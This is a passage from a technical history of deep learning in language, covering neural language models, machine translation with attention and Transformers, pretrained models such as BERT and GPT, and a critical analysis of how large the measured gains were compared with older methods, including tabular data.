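Ziser and Reichart (2017) wrote in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation* that the reasons for this success were still "not entirely understood". They returned to an idea that John Blitzer and colleagues had introduced in 2006, which relies on words called pivots. Pivots, such as "great" and "disappointing", indicate opinion and are common in reviews of two products. Blitzer's method learns to predict from the other words in a review whether each pivot occurs, which connects words particular to one product with words common to both.

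Ziser and Reichart built a network that does the same with a hidden layer. Unlike an autoencoder, it does not have to reconstruct the whole review. In a second version, they fixed the output weights to word2vec vectors, so that reviews containing "great" and reviews containing "excellent" would get similar codes. They ran all the methods under the same conditions on the 12 benchmark transfers, and also on transfer from product reviews to sentences from blogs:

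| Method | Accuracy on products | Accuracy on blogs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 73.1% | 65.2% |
| Blitzer's method | 74.3% | 70.5% |
| Linear denoisers | 75.9% | 71.7% |
| Linear denoisers, trained further to hide the product type | 76.1% | 71.6% |
| Network that predicts pivots | 77.0% | 71.8% |
| The same with word2vec vectors | 78.1% | 76.9% |

In Ziser and Reichart's tests on product reviews, linear denoisers removed about 10% of the errors, much less than the 26% that Chen and colleagues had reported on the larger collection. Among other differences, Ziser and Reichart learned features only from the two product types in each transfer, which Glorot and colleagues had found less effective, and their unlabelled reviews were mostly positive. The size of the gain thus depends a good deal on the data and the set-up.

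The fourth method in the table follows the recommendation of Ben-David's theory by training the features so that a second classifier cannot identify the product type. This added almost nothing, which agrees with Glorot's finding that opinions can transfer well while product types remain easy to tell apart. Predicting only the pivots worked better than reconstructing whole reviews, which suggests that autoencoders helped mainly by connecting product-specific words to shared opinion words, and that reconstructing everything else was partly wasted effort. Ziser and Reichart used the labelled reviews to choose the pivots, which puts into practice Bengio's proposal to use labels while learning a representation.

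## Language modelling, translation and pretrained language models

Much of the gain from neural networks in tagging and sentiment analysis came from unlabelled text. Until about 2014, researchers mostly used this text to learn vectors for single words or codes for lists of words. Networks trained to predict whole sequences of words learned more from it. These networks brought large gains first in speech recognition and translation, and from 2018 in most other language tasks.

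### Predicting the next word

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence, which is the *p*(*W*) in the formula for the older speech recogniser. For decades the standard method was the n-gram model, which counts sequences of *n* words. If a training text contains "sat on the" 200 times and "sat on the mat" 20 times, the model gives "mat" a probability of 20 / 200 = 0.1 after "sat on the". Most long sequences never occur in the training text, so the model reserves some probability for unseen ones and estimates it from the counts of shorter sequences. The best method for this, Kneser–Ney smoothing, became the usual baseline for neural language models.

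Researchers score a language model by its perplexity on a new text. For a text of *K* words,

perplexity = [1/*p*(*w*₁) × 1/*p*(*w*₂) × … × 1/*p*(*w*ₖ)]^(1/*K*),

where *p*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a model gives the three words of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The product is 2 × 10 × 50 = 1,000 and its cube root is 10, so on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

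Percentage falls in perplexity can look more impressive than they are. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity, called the cross-entropy, is the average number of bits needed to encode each word. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011) point out in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* that a 20% fall in perplexity reduces the cross-entropy by 4.8% if the perplexity started at 100, but by only 3.6% if it started at 500.

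### A neural language model in 2003

An n-gram model treats words as unrelated symbols, so seeing "The cat is walking in the bedroom" does not help it predict a sentence about a dog running in a room. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) used this example in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* to argue for word vectors. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, and so do "bedroom" and "room", a smooth function of those vectors gives similar probabilities to the training sentence and to many related sentences that the model has never seen.

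Their network looks up the vectors of the previous few words, joins them end to end into one list *x*, and computes a score for every word in the dictionary:

*y* = *b* + *Wx* + *U* tanh(*d* + *Hx*).

Here tanh is the non-linear function of the hidden layer, and the *Wx* term is an optional direct connection from the word vectors to the scores. The network turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, as the last layer of a speech network does. Backpropagation adjusts the word vectors together with the other weights. Collobert and Weston's ranking network and word2vec later used word vectors without these probabilities, which take a lot of computation.

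On 800,000 words from the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of American English, the best n-gram model had a test perplexity of 312. The network reached 276 on its own and 252 when the researchers averaged its probabilities with those of a simple n-gram model, 19% below the best n-gram model's perplexity. Similar networks had a perplexity of 268 with a hidden layer and 310 without one. The network improved when it used the previous four words instead of two, while the n-gram models hardly did.

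The gain was smaller on 14 million words of Associated Press news, from 117 to 109, or about 7%. Training took roughly three weeks on 40 processors for only five passes through the text. Almost all of the computation, 99.7% in one configuration, went into scoring the nearly 18,000 words in the dictionary.

### Recurrent networks and the Wall Street Journal result

Tomas Mikolov, who later led the work on word2vec, replaced the fixed window with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from word to word, as the model of note sequences did in music. The network computes the next word's probabilities from this memory alone, which can in principle preserve information from any earlier point in the text.

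The review by Bengio and colleagues summarises the result as a fall in perplexity from 140 to 102 and a fall in word error rate from 17.2% to 14.4% on Wall Street Journal speech. The two figures come from separate experiments. Mikolov and colleagues measured the perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a standard set of newspaper articles with 930,000 words for training:

| Model | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
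| Counts of up to five words | 141.2 |
| The same, with a bonus for recently used words | 125.7 |
| Best combination of older techniques | 116.6 |
| Network with a fixed window | 140.2 |
| One recurrent network | 124.7 |
| Average of more than 20 recurrent networks | 102.1 |

One recurrent network did only about as well as counting with a bonus for recent words. The perplexity of 102 came from averaging many networks, and it is 12% below that of the best combination of older techniques, not 27%. Adding the plain five-word counts to the average lowered the perplexity further, to 95.5, so the networks and the counts made different mistakes.

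In the second experiment, a speech recogniser listed its 100 most probable transcripts of each recording. Mikolov and colleagues then rescored these transcripts with recurrent networks trained on 37 million words of New York Times text and chose the best. The recogniser's analysis of sound did not change, so the 16% relative reduction in word errors came from better prediction of language.

Mikolov's (2012) lecture slides, *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, include a sentence about currency trading in Tokyo. The recogniser with five-word counts wrote that "the unit" increased against the dollar, while the recurrent network chose "the yen". Five-word counts use only the four previous words as context, and "Tokyo" was further back. But in another sentence, the network replaced the German "mark" with the German "market", which looks like a mistake.

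Better baselines reduced the gain here too. In the first experiments, described in *Recurrent neural network based language model* (Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues, 2010), the word error rate fell by around 18% on the Wall Street Journal, where the recogniser was simple, and by around 5% on a much harder task. On broadcast news, with a carefully tuned IBM recogniser and 400 million words of text, three recurrent networks lowered the rate from 13.1% to 11.7%, or about 11%. IBM's own best language model had already reached 12.5%, so the reduction relative to that model was about 6%.

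On held-out Wall Street Journal recordings, the networks' relative reduction in word errors rose from 10.9% with 675,000 words of training text to 16.4% with 37 million. This was encouraging because an influential 2001 study by Joshua Goodman had found that the advantages of many advanced language models vanished as the amount of text grew. Results at still larger scales were mixed for some years. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016) notes that recurrent networks had worked very well in combination with n-gram models but worse by themselves. Its networks then lowered the record perplexity for a single model on a benchmark of about a billion words from 51.3 to 30.0, far better than n-gram models.

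### Neural parts in older translation systems

The standard translation system of the 2000s was phrase-based. It stored pairs of short phrases from human-translated texts, assembled many candidate translations from them, and chose the one with the highest weighted sum of scores. One score came from a language model of the target language, so a better language model could improve translation much as it improved speech recognition. Schwenk, Rousseau and Attik (2012), in *Large, Pruned or Continuous Space Language Models on a GPU*, explain that a language model for speech recognition must choose between words that sound alike, such as "ate" and "eight", while one for translation must also sort out word order.

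Researchers usually score machine translations with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many of the one- to four-word sequences in the output also occur in human translations. Good translations of the same sentence can use different words, so even a skilled translator scores far below 100. BLEU therefore can't be treated as an error rate or used to calculate a relative error reduction.

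Schwenk and Koehn (2008), in *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, had already gained more than two BLEU points by re-ranking candidate translations with neural language models. In 2012 Schwenk and colleagues tested the idea on Arabic-to-English translation against a very strong baseline, an n-gram model built from five billion words that needed about 70 gigabytes of memory. Their network, trained on a selected tenth of that text, had a perplexity of 56.9, compared with 71.1 for the baseline. Re-ranking the 1,000 best candidates for each sentence raised BLEU from 50.8 to 52.3 on news and from 35.2 to 36.5 on web text.

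Devlin, Zbib and colleagues (2014), in *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, added source words to the network's input. The network predicts each word of the translation from the three words before it and 11 source words around the corresponding one. An ordinary language model measures only how fluent the English is, but this network also measures how well the English matches the Arabic.

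Such a network could normally score only about 110 word sequences a second, too slow to use while the system was still assembling candidate translations. Devlin and colleagues trained it so that the exponentials of its scores add up to nearly one without the usual division, which let the system compute one word's score without scoring the rest of the dictionary. They also calculated each word's contribution to the first hidden layer in advance. With both changes, the network could score 1.4 million sequences a second.

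The network and its variants raised BLEU from 49.8 to 52.8 for Arabic and from 33.4 to 34.7 for Chinese. The system they were added to already included a recurrent language model and scored higher than the winners of a 2012 contest on the same test. With a simpler starting system, the gain for Arabic was 6.3 points.

### Translation with a single network

In 2014 several groups tried to do without phrase pairs and hand-chosen scores altogether. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used two recurrent networks. The first, the encoder, reads the source sentence and ends with a list *v* of 8,000 numbers. The second, the decoder, is a language model for the target language that starts from *v*:

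*p*(translation | source) = the product, over all positions *t*, of *p*(*y*ₜ | *v*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

Both are long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. Their units have learned gates that control what the memory keeps, so they can use information from many steps earlier. To translate, the system extends a few partial translations one word at a time and keeps only the most probable ones at each step.

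Sutskever and colleagues trained neural networks on 12 million pairs of English and French sentences, which took about ten days on eight graphics processors. Reversing the word order of the English sentences raised the BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6. They think this helped because it put the first English words close to the first French ones, which made the links between them easier to learn. Averaging the predictions of five networks gave a score of 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline. The best system in the 2014 contest, which did not rely on a neural network alone, scored 37.0 on the same test.

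The encoder must fit a whole sentence into one list of numbers, however long the sentence is. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this restriction with a method now called attention. Their encoder keeps a separate vector *h*ⱼ for every source word. It joins the memories of two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards, so each vector also reflects the words around its own. Before writing word *i*, a small network compares the decoder's current memory with each *h*ⱼ and gives a score *e*ᵢⱼ. The system turns the scores into weights and averages the vectors:

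*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*e*ᵢⱼ) / (the sum of exp(*e*ᵢₖ) over all source words *k*),

*c*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ₁*h*₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ᵢₙ*h*ₙ.

The decoder uses *c*ᵢ to choose the word. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", it needs information about both English words, because the French article may be "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the noun. With invented scores of 2 for "the" and 1 for "man", and very low scores elsewhere, the weights are 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72 / 10.11 = 0.27. Backpropagation trains the scoring network with the rest of the system, without labels showing which words correspond. The resulting weights mostly matched the correspondences a person would draw, including the reversed order of "European Economic Area" in French.

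Attention raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8 in otherwise similar networks, and longer training raised it to 28.5. The network without attention did much worse on long sentences, while the best one showed no decline even at 50 words or more. Many of its remaining errors came from its vocabulary of only 30,000 words. On sentences with no words outside that vocabulary, it scored 36.2, slightly above the 35.6 of a phrase-based system that was also trained on an extra 418 million words of French.

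A year later, networks with attention outscored the older systems on a harder language pair. For English to German, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reports scores of 14.0 for a network without attention, 20.7 for the phrase-based system that won the 2014 contest, and 23.0 for eight networks with attention whose predictions were averaged.

*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by researchers at Google, introduced the Transformer, which has no recurrent memory. In each layer, the network computes three vectors from each word's current representation: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. For word *i*, it gives each word *j* a score of *q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*, where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. It then turns the scores into weights as above and bases word *i*'s new representation on the weighted average of the values. Because the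 computer can process all the words at once, training is much faster on graphics processors. The Transformer scored 41.8 on the English–French test on which the best system of 2014 had scored 37.0, though it learned from three times as many sentence pairs as Sutskever's networks.

### What human judges found in 2015 and 2016

In 2015 Manning wrote in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* that deep learning's gains on higher-level language tasks were still "more modest than sudden 25% or 50% error reductions" and came mostly from word vectors, not depth. He saw the power of deep systems starting to show in neural translation, and human evaluations soon supported him.

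At a 2015 contest on translating TED talks, professional translators corrected several systems' translations from English into German. Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues analysed these corrections in *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (2016). The neural system needed 26% less editing than the best phrase-based one. It misplaced verbs, a frequent problem in German, 70% less often, but chose wrong words only 17% less often. But its quality fell faster as sentences grew longer. In a 2016 contest on translating news, according to *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017), human judges ranked neural systems significantly higher in eight of the nine language directions where both kinds competed. In that paper's own test, people marked every error in the output of three systems, and the neural one made 54% fewer errors than the plain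 phrase-based one.

Google compared its new neural system with its older one before replacing it. For each pair of languages, raters saw 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, each with three translations: one from the old system, one from the new, and one by a person. They scored them from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports averages of 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64. The widely quoted 60% reduction in errors is the share of the gap between the old system and the human translator that the new system closed:

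(4.263 − 3.694) / (4.636 − 3.694) = 0.60.

This calculation treats human translations as free of errors, although raters scored them well below the perfect score of 6. Measured against a perfect score, the reduction is about 25%. The test also used single sentences, which leave out the difficulties of translating a connected text. Raters still saw a clear improvement in all six language directions compared.

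### ELMo, GPT and BERT

Training a translation system requires pairs of translated sentences, and most other language tasks have far fewer labelled examples. In 2018, three systems showed that a network trained only to predict words could help with many of these tasks.

Word2vec and similar methods give a word the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" has one vector whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. ELMo, from Matthew Peters and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, addressed this weakness with a pair of recurrent language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, trained on the benchmark of about a billion words. A word's vector is a weighted average of the networks' layers' outputs at that position, so it depends on the whole sentence. Researchers could feed these vectors to an existing system and leave ELMo's own weights fixed.

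Adding ELMo to six strong systems lowered their errors by 6% to 25%. In name recognition, F1 rose from 90.2 to 92.2 on the newspaper test where SENNA had scored 89.6 in 2011. In semantic role labelling, errors fell by about 17% on a newer collection.

GPT, which OpenAI released in June 2018, is a 12-layer Transformer trained to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI then replaced the output layer and continued training all the weights on labelled examples for each task, a step called fine-tuning. Researchers had reused the hidden layers of networks trained on ImageNet for other image tasks in the same way since 2014.

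Jacob Devlin and three colleagues at Google presented BERT in October 2018. They selected 15% of the words in a passage, hid most of them, and trained the network to restore the originals. Unlike GPT, BERT can use the words on both sides of a gap. The method resembles the denoising autoencoder that Glorot and colleagues trained on product reviews, but it keeps the words in order. BERT also learned to predict whether one passage follows another. The larger version has 24 layers and 340 million weights.

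### Scores on the paraphrase corpus and the Treebank

BERT's developers tested it on GLUE, a collection of nine tasks on understanding sentences that researchers at New York University and other institutions had released earlier in 2018. Two of the nine are the Microsoft paraphrase corpus and the positive-or-negative version of the Sentiment Treebank. Their test sets are the ones that earlier researchers had used, so the scores continue the series that began with the recursive autoencoders of 2011:

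| System | Paraphrase accuracy | Paraphrase F1 | Sentiment accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "paraphrase" | 66.5% | 79.9 | |
| Recursive autoencoders, 2011 | 76.8% | 83.6 | 82.4% |
| Weighted word counts, 2013 | 80.4% | 86.0 | |
| Tensor network, 2013 | | | 85.4% |
| Kim's convolutional network, 2014 | | | 88.1% |
| GPT, 2018 | | 82.3 | 91.3% |
| BERT, 2018 | 85.4% | 89.3 | 94.9% |
| T5, 2019 | 90.4% | 92.8 | 97.5% |
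| Crowd workers | 80.8% | 86.3 | 97.8% |

The entry for crowd workers comes from Nangia and Bowman's experiment, and T5 is a Google network with 11 billion weights.

On sentiment, BERT made 57% fewer errors than Kim's network and 65% fewer than the tensor network. On paraphrases, it made 37% fewer errors than the 2011 network. This gain is far too large to be due to chance, even on the small paraphrase corpus. BERT classified about 148 more pairs correctly than the 2011 network, whose own lead had been about 12 pairs.

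GPT was worse at identifying paraphrases than the 2011 network. Its F1 was only 2.4 points above that of a program that labels every pair a paraphrase. Until BERT, the best published F1 on this corpus was 86.0, which Ji and Eisenstein reached in 2013 without a neural network. Large gains in language therefore did not come all at once or from pretraining alone.

### What had changed since 2011

GPT's developers measured the value of pretraining by also training the same network from random weights. The version trained from random weights scored 84.0% on sentiment, less than the tensor network of 2013, and its F1 of 79.4 on paraphrases was slightly lower than the score for always answering "paraphrase". Pretraining removed 46% of the errors on sentiment. It supplied every layer of GPT, whereas in 2011 it had given the paraphrase and sentiment networks little more than a table of word vectors.

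Context on both sides of a word mattered too, at least for comparing sentences. A version of BERT trained to read only from left to right was 77.5% accurate at recognizing paraphrases in held-out data, compared with 86.5% for the standard model. On sentiment, the scores were much closer, at 92.1% and 92.6%. A likely reason is that the input places the two sentences being compared one after the other, so a left-to-right network must represent the first before it has seen the second, while BERT can compare each word with the words of both.

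The amount of training text explains only part of this progress, since the way networks used text had changed more than its quantity. Collobert and colleagues had trained on 852 million words by 2011, and GPT's books contained a similar number. BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words, roughly a thirtieth of the 100 billion used to train the word2vec vectors in Kim's work. The amount of text did matter later. In 2019, Facebook's RoBERTa kept BERT's design, trained longer on about ten times as much text, and did better on GLUE.

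More computing power made the larger networks possible. SENNA's word vectors took about seven weeks to train, using a network with one hidden layer. Google trained the larger BERT in four days on 64 specialised chips, each far faster than the processors of 2011. Depth now improved results on tasks where it had once added little. With layers of the same width, going from 3 layers to 12 raised BERT's accuracy on held-out data from 79.8% to 86.7% on paraphrases and from 88.4% to 92.9% on sentiment. The perplexity of its guesses at hidden words fell from 5.8 to 4.0 with the same change. The networks that predicted words better also did better on both tasks, and speech and translation researchers had found the same pattern with their language models.

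### These tasks in 2025 and 2026

GLUE soon stopped being a useful test. BERT's average score was 80.5, against an estimated 87.1 for people, and systems passed the human figure in mid-2019. Some of GLUE's creators helped build a harder collection, SuperGLUE, and systems passed the human estimate on it in early 2021.

The general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 no longer need a separately trained version for each task. A user can simply ask whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether a review is favourable. Developers of leading models have largely stopped reporting scores on the two benchmarks. A higher score would also reveal little, because inconsistent labels account for many of the remaining errors on the paraphrase corpus, and the training data of a model trained on much of the public web may include the film reviews.

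Translation has kept its own tests for longer. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) report in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* that most translation companies had adopted neural systems. In their experiment with more than 30 professionals, better systems led to fewer corrections, but BLEU scores did not reliably predict how long post-editing took or how good the final text was. In 2024, general-purpose language models overtook specialised systems for most language pairs in the main annual translation contest. The organisers of the 2025 contest called for harder test texts.

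Automatic scores have become less useful for comparing good systems. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares three current systems on specialised texts, with and without human correction. The automatic metrics showed only minor differences between the systems and very little improvement after correction. Human evaluators ranked the systems differently. They rated DeepL's raw translations highest, but after correction they preferred Systran's, which averaged 89.7 against 84.5 for DeepL's.

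## How large the gains were, and what they show about generality

Pretrained language models brought large gains starting in 2018, but the claims for learned representations date from around 2012, when results were much more uneven.

### The gains on one scale

The table compares results from 2011 and 2012 by relative error reduction, measured against the older system that the researchers used for comparison. For F1 scores, the error is 100 minus the score, and for music tags it is the share of wrongly ordered pairs.

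| Task | Training data | Earlier error | Network's error | Relative reduction | Simpler method that soon did as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 1.2 million photographs | 26.2% | 15.3% | 41% | None known |
| Telephone speech (RT03S) | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% | None known |
| Opinions on a new type of product | 1,600 labelled reviews, thousands unlabelled | 21.3% | 16.7% | 22% | Linear denoisers |
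| Music tags | 14,660 clips | 16.9% | 13.9% | 18% | A single hidden layer gave half the gain |
| Voice search | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% | None known |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 37 million words of text | 16.9% | 14.4% | 15% | None known |
| Broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% | None known |
| Paraphrases | 4,076 sentence pairs | 23.9% | 23.2% | 3% | Translation metrics |
| Opinions in film reviews | 10,662 sentences, including the test | 22.7% | 22.3% | 2% | Linear classifier with word pairs |
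| Parts of speech | 912,344 labelled words | 2.76% | 2.71% | 2% | An older tagger was already better |
| Semantic roles | 950,028 labelled words | 22.1% | 24.5% | −11% | The older system stayed ahead |

In all five tests on written text, a simpler or older method either already beat the network or soon matched it. The ImageNet figure would be 37% without the two networks that learned from extra photographs. For newspaper speech, the table uses the stronger of two baselines that Bengio and colleagues list, a language model trained to favour correct transcripts. They also report that accuracy in choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word rose from 67.8% to 70.2%, which is 7% fewer errors. That result covers only sentences with a subject, verb and object, because the system could not handle others.

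Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford University, had been making such comparisons in his talks. In March 2011, Ng (2011), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning and Deep Learning*, told a meeting of vision researchers that algorithms that learned features from unlabelled data could replace hand-designed ones in vision, audio and text. His group had already tried the idea on sound. Lee, Largman and colleagues (2009), in *Unsupervised feature learning for audio classification using convolutional deep belief networks*, found that features learned from unlabelled speech corresponded to phones. Slides from a later talk by Ng, which Microsoft posted in January 2013, compare his group's accuracy with the best earlier results on nine tests:

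| Test | Earlier best | Learned features | Relative error reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions in video (KTH) | 92.1% | 93.9% | 23% |
| Lip reading (AVLetters) | 58.9% | 65.8% | 17% |
| Actions in video (YouTube) | 71.2% | 75.8% | 16% |
| Photographs of toys (NORB) | 94.4% | 95.0% | 11% |
| Actions in film (Hollywood2) | 48% | 53% | 10% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 80.5% | 82.0% | 8% |
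| Actions in video (UCF) | 85.6% | 86.5% | 6% |
| Opinions in text | 77.3% | 77.7% | 2% |
| Paraphrases | 76.1% | 76.4% | 1% |

The gains are smallest for text here too. The paraphrase paper reports 76.8%, which is still only 3% fewer errors. Another table in Ng's slides lists K-means at 97.0% on NORB, higher than the 95.0% he listed as the success of feature learning.

### Why the percentages can mislead

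A gain can look large or small depending on whether it is measured in accuracy or in errors. Ng's slides describe a network with 1.15 billion weights that trained for a week on 1,000 machines, using 10 million unlabeled YouTube images. It then helped to sort 16 million ImageNet photographs into more than 20,000 categories. Accuracy doubled from the previous best of 9.5% to 19.2%, but the error rate fell only from 90.5% to 80.8%, a relative reduction of 11%. On an easy test such as KTH, by contrast, a gain of 1.8 points in accuracy removed 23% of the errors.

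Some errors are impossible to remove because people themselves disagree about the right answer. If *f* is the error rate that remains for this reason, a fairer measure is

(old error − new error) / (old error − *f*).

A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on ImageNet. Using that as *f* raises the error reduction for the five-network average from 37% to (26.2 − 16.4) / (26.2 − 5) = 46%. On paraphrases, programs reached 92% accuracy by 2020, so *f* is at most 8% and the 2011 network's error reduction is at most 0.7 / 15.9, or about 4%. A human ceiling therefore doesn't explain why that gain was small. The ceiling may matter more for part-of-speech tagging, where the older system already mislabelled fewer than 3 words in 100.

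The size of the test set limits the precision of any measured reduction in errors. On ImageNet, combining the extremes of the two systems' error-rate intervals puts the reduction for the five-network average between 35% and 40%. The paraphrase network's lead over the earlier system was only 12 pairs. If the two disagreed on 165 pairs, as two similar systems did, the standard error of that lead is √165, or about 13 pairs, and the 95% range runs from 13 pairs behind to 37 pairs ahead. The earlier system made about 412 errors, so the true reduction could lie anywhere between −3% and 9%. In an interview, *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014), Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that much of the field's literature lacked such error bars.

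Jordan also warned that people who test many hypotheses will find some that succeed by luck. A list of record results has this problem. Suppose ten groups each build a paraphrase system that is no better than the old one, and chance moves each comparison independently by about 0.75 points. On average, the luckiest of the ten will appear to lead by about 1.1 points, more than the 0.7-point lead in 2011, and the other nine groups will probably not publish.

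The choice of examples can make gains look larger even when each result is sound. Bengio and colleagues give the reductions for telephone speech and voice search, but not the 7% reduction on broadcast news or the 9% on YouTube, where the baselines were stronger. Weak baselines, like those in the sentiment tests, have the same effect.

The gains on telephone speech and ImageNet are far too large for these problems to explain, but the gains on paraphrases, film reviews and parts of speech are small enough that the problems make them indistinguishable from zero.

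### Rival explanations of the pattern

Manning quotes Jordan as saying, in an online question session in September 2014, that he was much less convinced by deep learning's results in language than by those in vision. Jordan was also less convinced that the way forward in language was to combine huge amounts of data with "black-box learning architectures". Gomes reports that in the October interview Jordan called deep learning largely a rebranding of neural networks and said its main success was the convolutional network, an idea already present in the previous wave.

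The table supports Jordan's first doubt, which Manning agreed with in 2015. Manning suggested that really dramatic gains might be possible only on "true signal processing tasks", meaning tasks such as speech and vision whose input is a physical measurement. His example was Google's voicemail transcription, where a recurrent network had just cut errors by 49%. One reason to expect such a difference is that words are already human categories. Someone who writes "dog" has recognised the animal, while a program given a photograph must recognise it from brightness values.

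But the kind of input alone does not predict the size of the gains. Errors fell by 7% on broadcast news and 32% on telephone calls, though both are recordings of speech. Later results in language also rule out the strong form of Manning's suggestion, since pretrained models removed more than half of the errors on film reviews. He had presented it only as a possibility. He was less convinced by Jordan's second doubt, and these results count against it too, because the models combined a general architecture with billions of words.

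The amount of labelled data explains more. At 100 frames a second, 309 hours of speech contain about 111 million labelled frames. ImageNet had 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the paraphrase corpus had 4,076 labelled pairs. Jordan attributed some of the recent progress in vision to supervised training on large datasets, not to unsupervised learning. Ng's slides list two settings in which deep learning worked, one with plenty of labelled data and one with a little labelled data and a lot of unlabelled data. The product reviews belong to the second setting.

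Labels alone do not produce large gains, however. The part-of-speech tagger had 912,344 labelled words and gained almost nothing, because the existing features were already very good. Linguists can describe many of the clues to a word's grammatical class, such as its ending or the word before it, and programmers can turn these into features. Nobody has a comparable description of how the pixels of a cat differ from those of a dog. Speech fits this explanation, since the gain was small where engineers had already built in an adjustment for each speaker.

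The evidence therefore suggests that learned representations help most when data are plentiful and experts have not already captured the important regularities. In 2012 these conditions fit photographs and telephone speech better than labelled sentences. This pattern also explains the large gains in language after 2018, when networks learned about whole sentences from unlabelled text.

### One method for many kinds of data

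That explanation covers when the gains are large. Whether they also show generality depends on what is claimed to be general.

Backpropagation through a few layers helped with sound, photographs and, to a lesser extent, text. This is good evidence that the method is general, meaning that it works on many kinds of data and learns new features for each. But the procedure differed greatly between cases. The ImageNet network applied its detectors at every position, the speech network worked inside a hidden Markov model on inputs based on human hearing, and the paraphrase network followed a parse tree. Researchers replaced much of the work of designing features with choosing an architecture, which also takes knowledge of the subject.

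Ng's slides present a stronger idea, the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. It is based on animal experiments from 1989 and 1992, in which brain areas that normally process touch or sound learned to process sight. The reasoning is that if one piece of brain tissue can learn to process any of these senses, a single algorithm may be enough for all of them. Jordan rejected this kind of support, telling Gomes that researchers do not know how the brain learns and that it very probably does nothing like backpropagation. Even if the brain did use a single algorithm, it would not follow that backpropagation was equally general.

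The clearest limit to the general method was tabular data, such as patient records or bank accounts, with a row for each case and a column for each property. The standard methods here are gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether a house is larger than 100 square metres, and gives an answer for each group of cases. Boosting builds a prediction from many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it:

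*F*ₘ(*x*) = *F*ₘ₋₁(*x*) + *η* × *t*ₘ(*x*),

where *t*ₘ is the new tree and *η* is a small step size. Suppose the average price of a house is 300,000, so that every prediction starts there, and a particular large house cost 380,000. The first tree puts it in a group of large houses that cost on average 60,000 more than predicted. With *η* = 0.1, the prediction for this house rises to 306,000. The next tree is fitted to the errors that remain, and so on for hundreds of trees.

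According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), three studies from 2022, ten years after the ImageNet result, found that tree-based methods outperform deep learning on tabular data in most cases. *TabTune* (2025) gives several reasons: columns hold different kinds of data, datasets are often small, the relationship between columns and answers is complicated, and there had been no large-scale pretraining like that for images and text. Tables also do not fit some of the assumptions behind deep learning. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but the order of columns in a table is arbitrary, so neighbouring columns, such as age and postcode, may have little in common.

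The success of trees complicates the counting argument for distributed representations. Bengio and colleagues group decision trees with clustering, as methods that need about as many parameters as the regions they distinguish. That is true of a single tree, but a sum of many trees can distinguish far more regions, because each tree divides the cases differently and the divisions overlap. Boosted trees thus get some of the efficiency of a distributed representation without layers of learned features.

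Neural networks have since closed much of the gap. *TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark, found that boosted trees were still strong, but that deep learning had caught up when it had more computing time and researchers averaged the predictions of several versions of a network. Pretrained models did best on the smaller datasets, and combining different kinds of model gave the best results overall. Some pretrained models, such as TabPFN, learned from many artificial tables. They take the labelled rows of a new table as input and predict the missing labels without further training.

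Tabular foundation models have developed quickly. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) cites the new versions TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2, and Google's TabFM. *OmniTabBench* (2026) compared eight models at their standard settings on 1,815 tables, about 12 times as many as an earlier evaluation of TabPFN used. Tables are therefore no longer a clear exception to the general method. But networks needed new forms of pretraining to become competitive on them, and nobody in 2012 could have inferred this success from the results on speech and photographs.

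### The two transfer challenges of 2011

A general method might still learn features that help only with the task at hand. Bengio and colleagues considered two 2011 competitions the most impressive evidence that features can be reusable, meaning that once learned, they also help with other tasks or data of the same kind.

Guyon, Dror and colleagues (2012) describe the first contest, which they organised, in *Analysis of the IJCNN 2011 UTL challenge*. It used five datasets: historical Arabic handwriting, videos of human actions, small photographs, ecological measurements from the US Forest Service, and Reuters news articles. Each had between about 70,000 and 573,000 examples for learning. The categories in the final test differed from those available to the contestants. In the photographs, for example, a team might learn from cars, houses and trees and then be tested on horses, chairs and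 computers.

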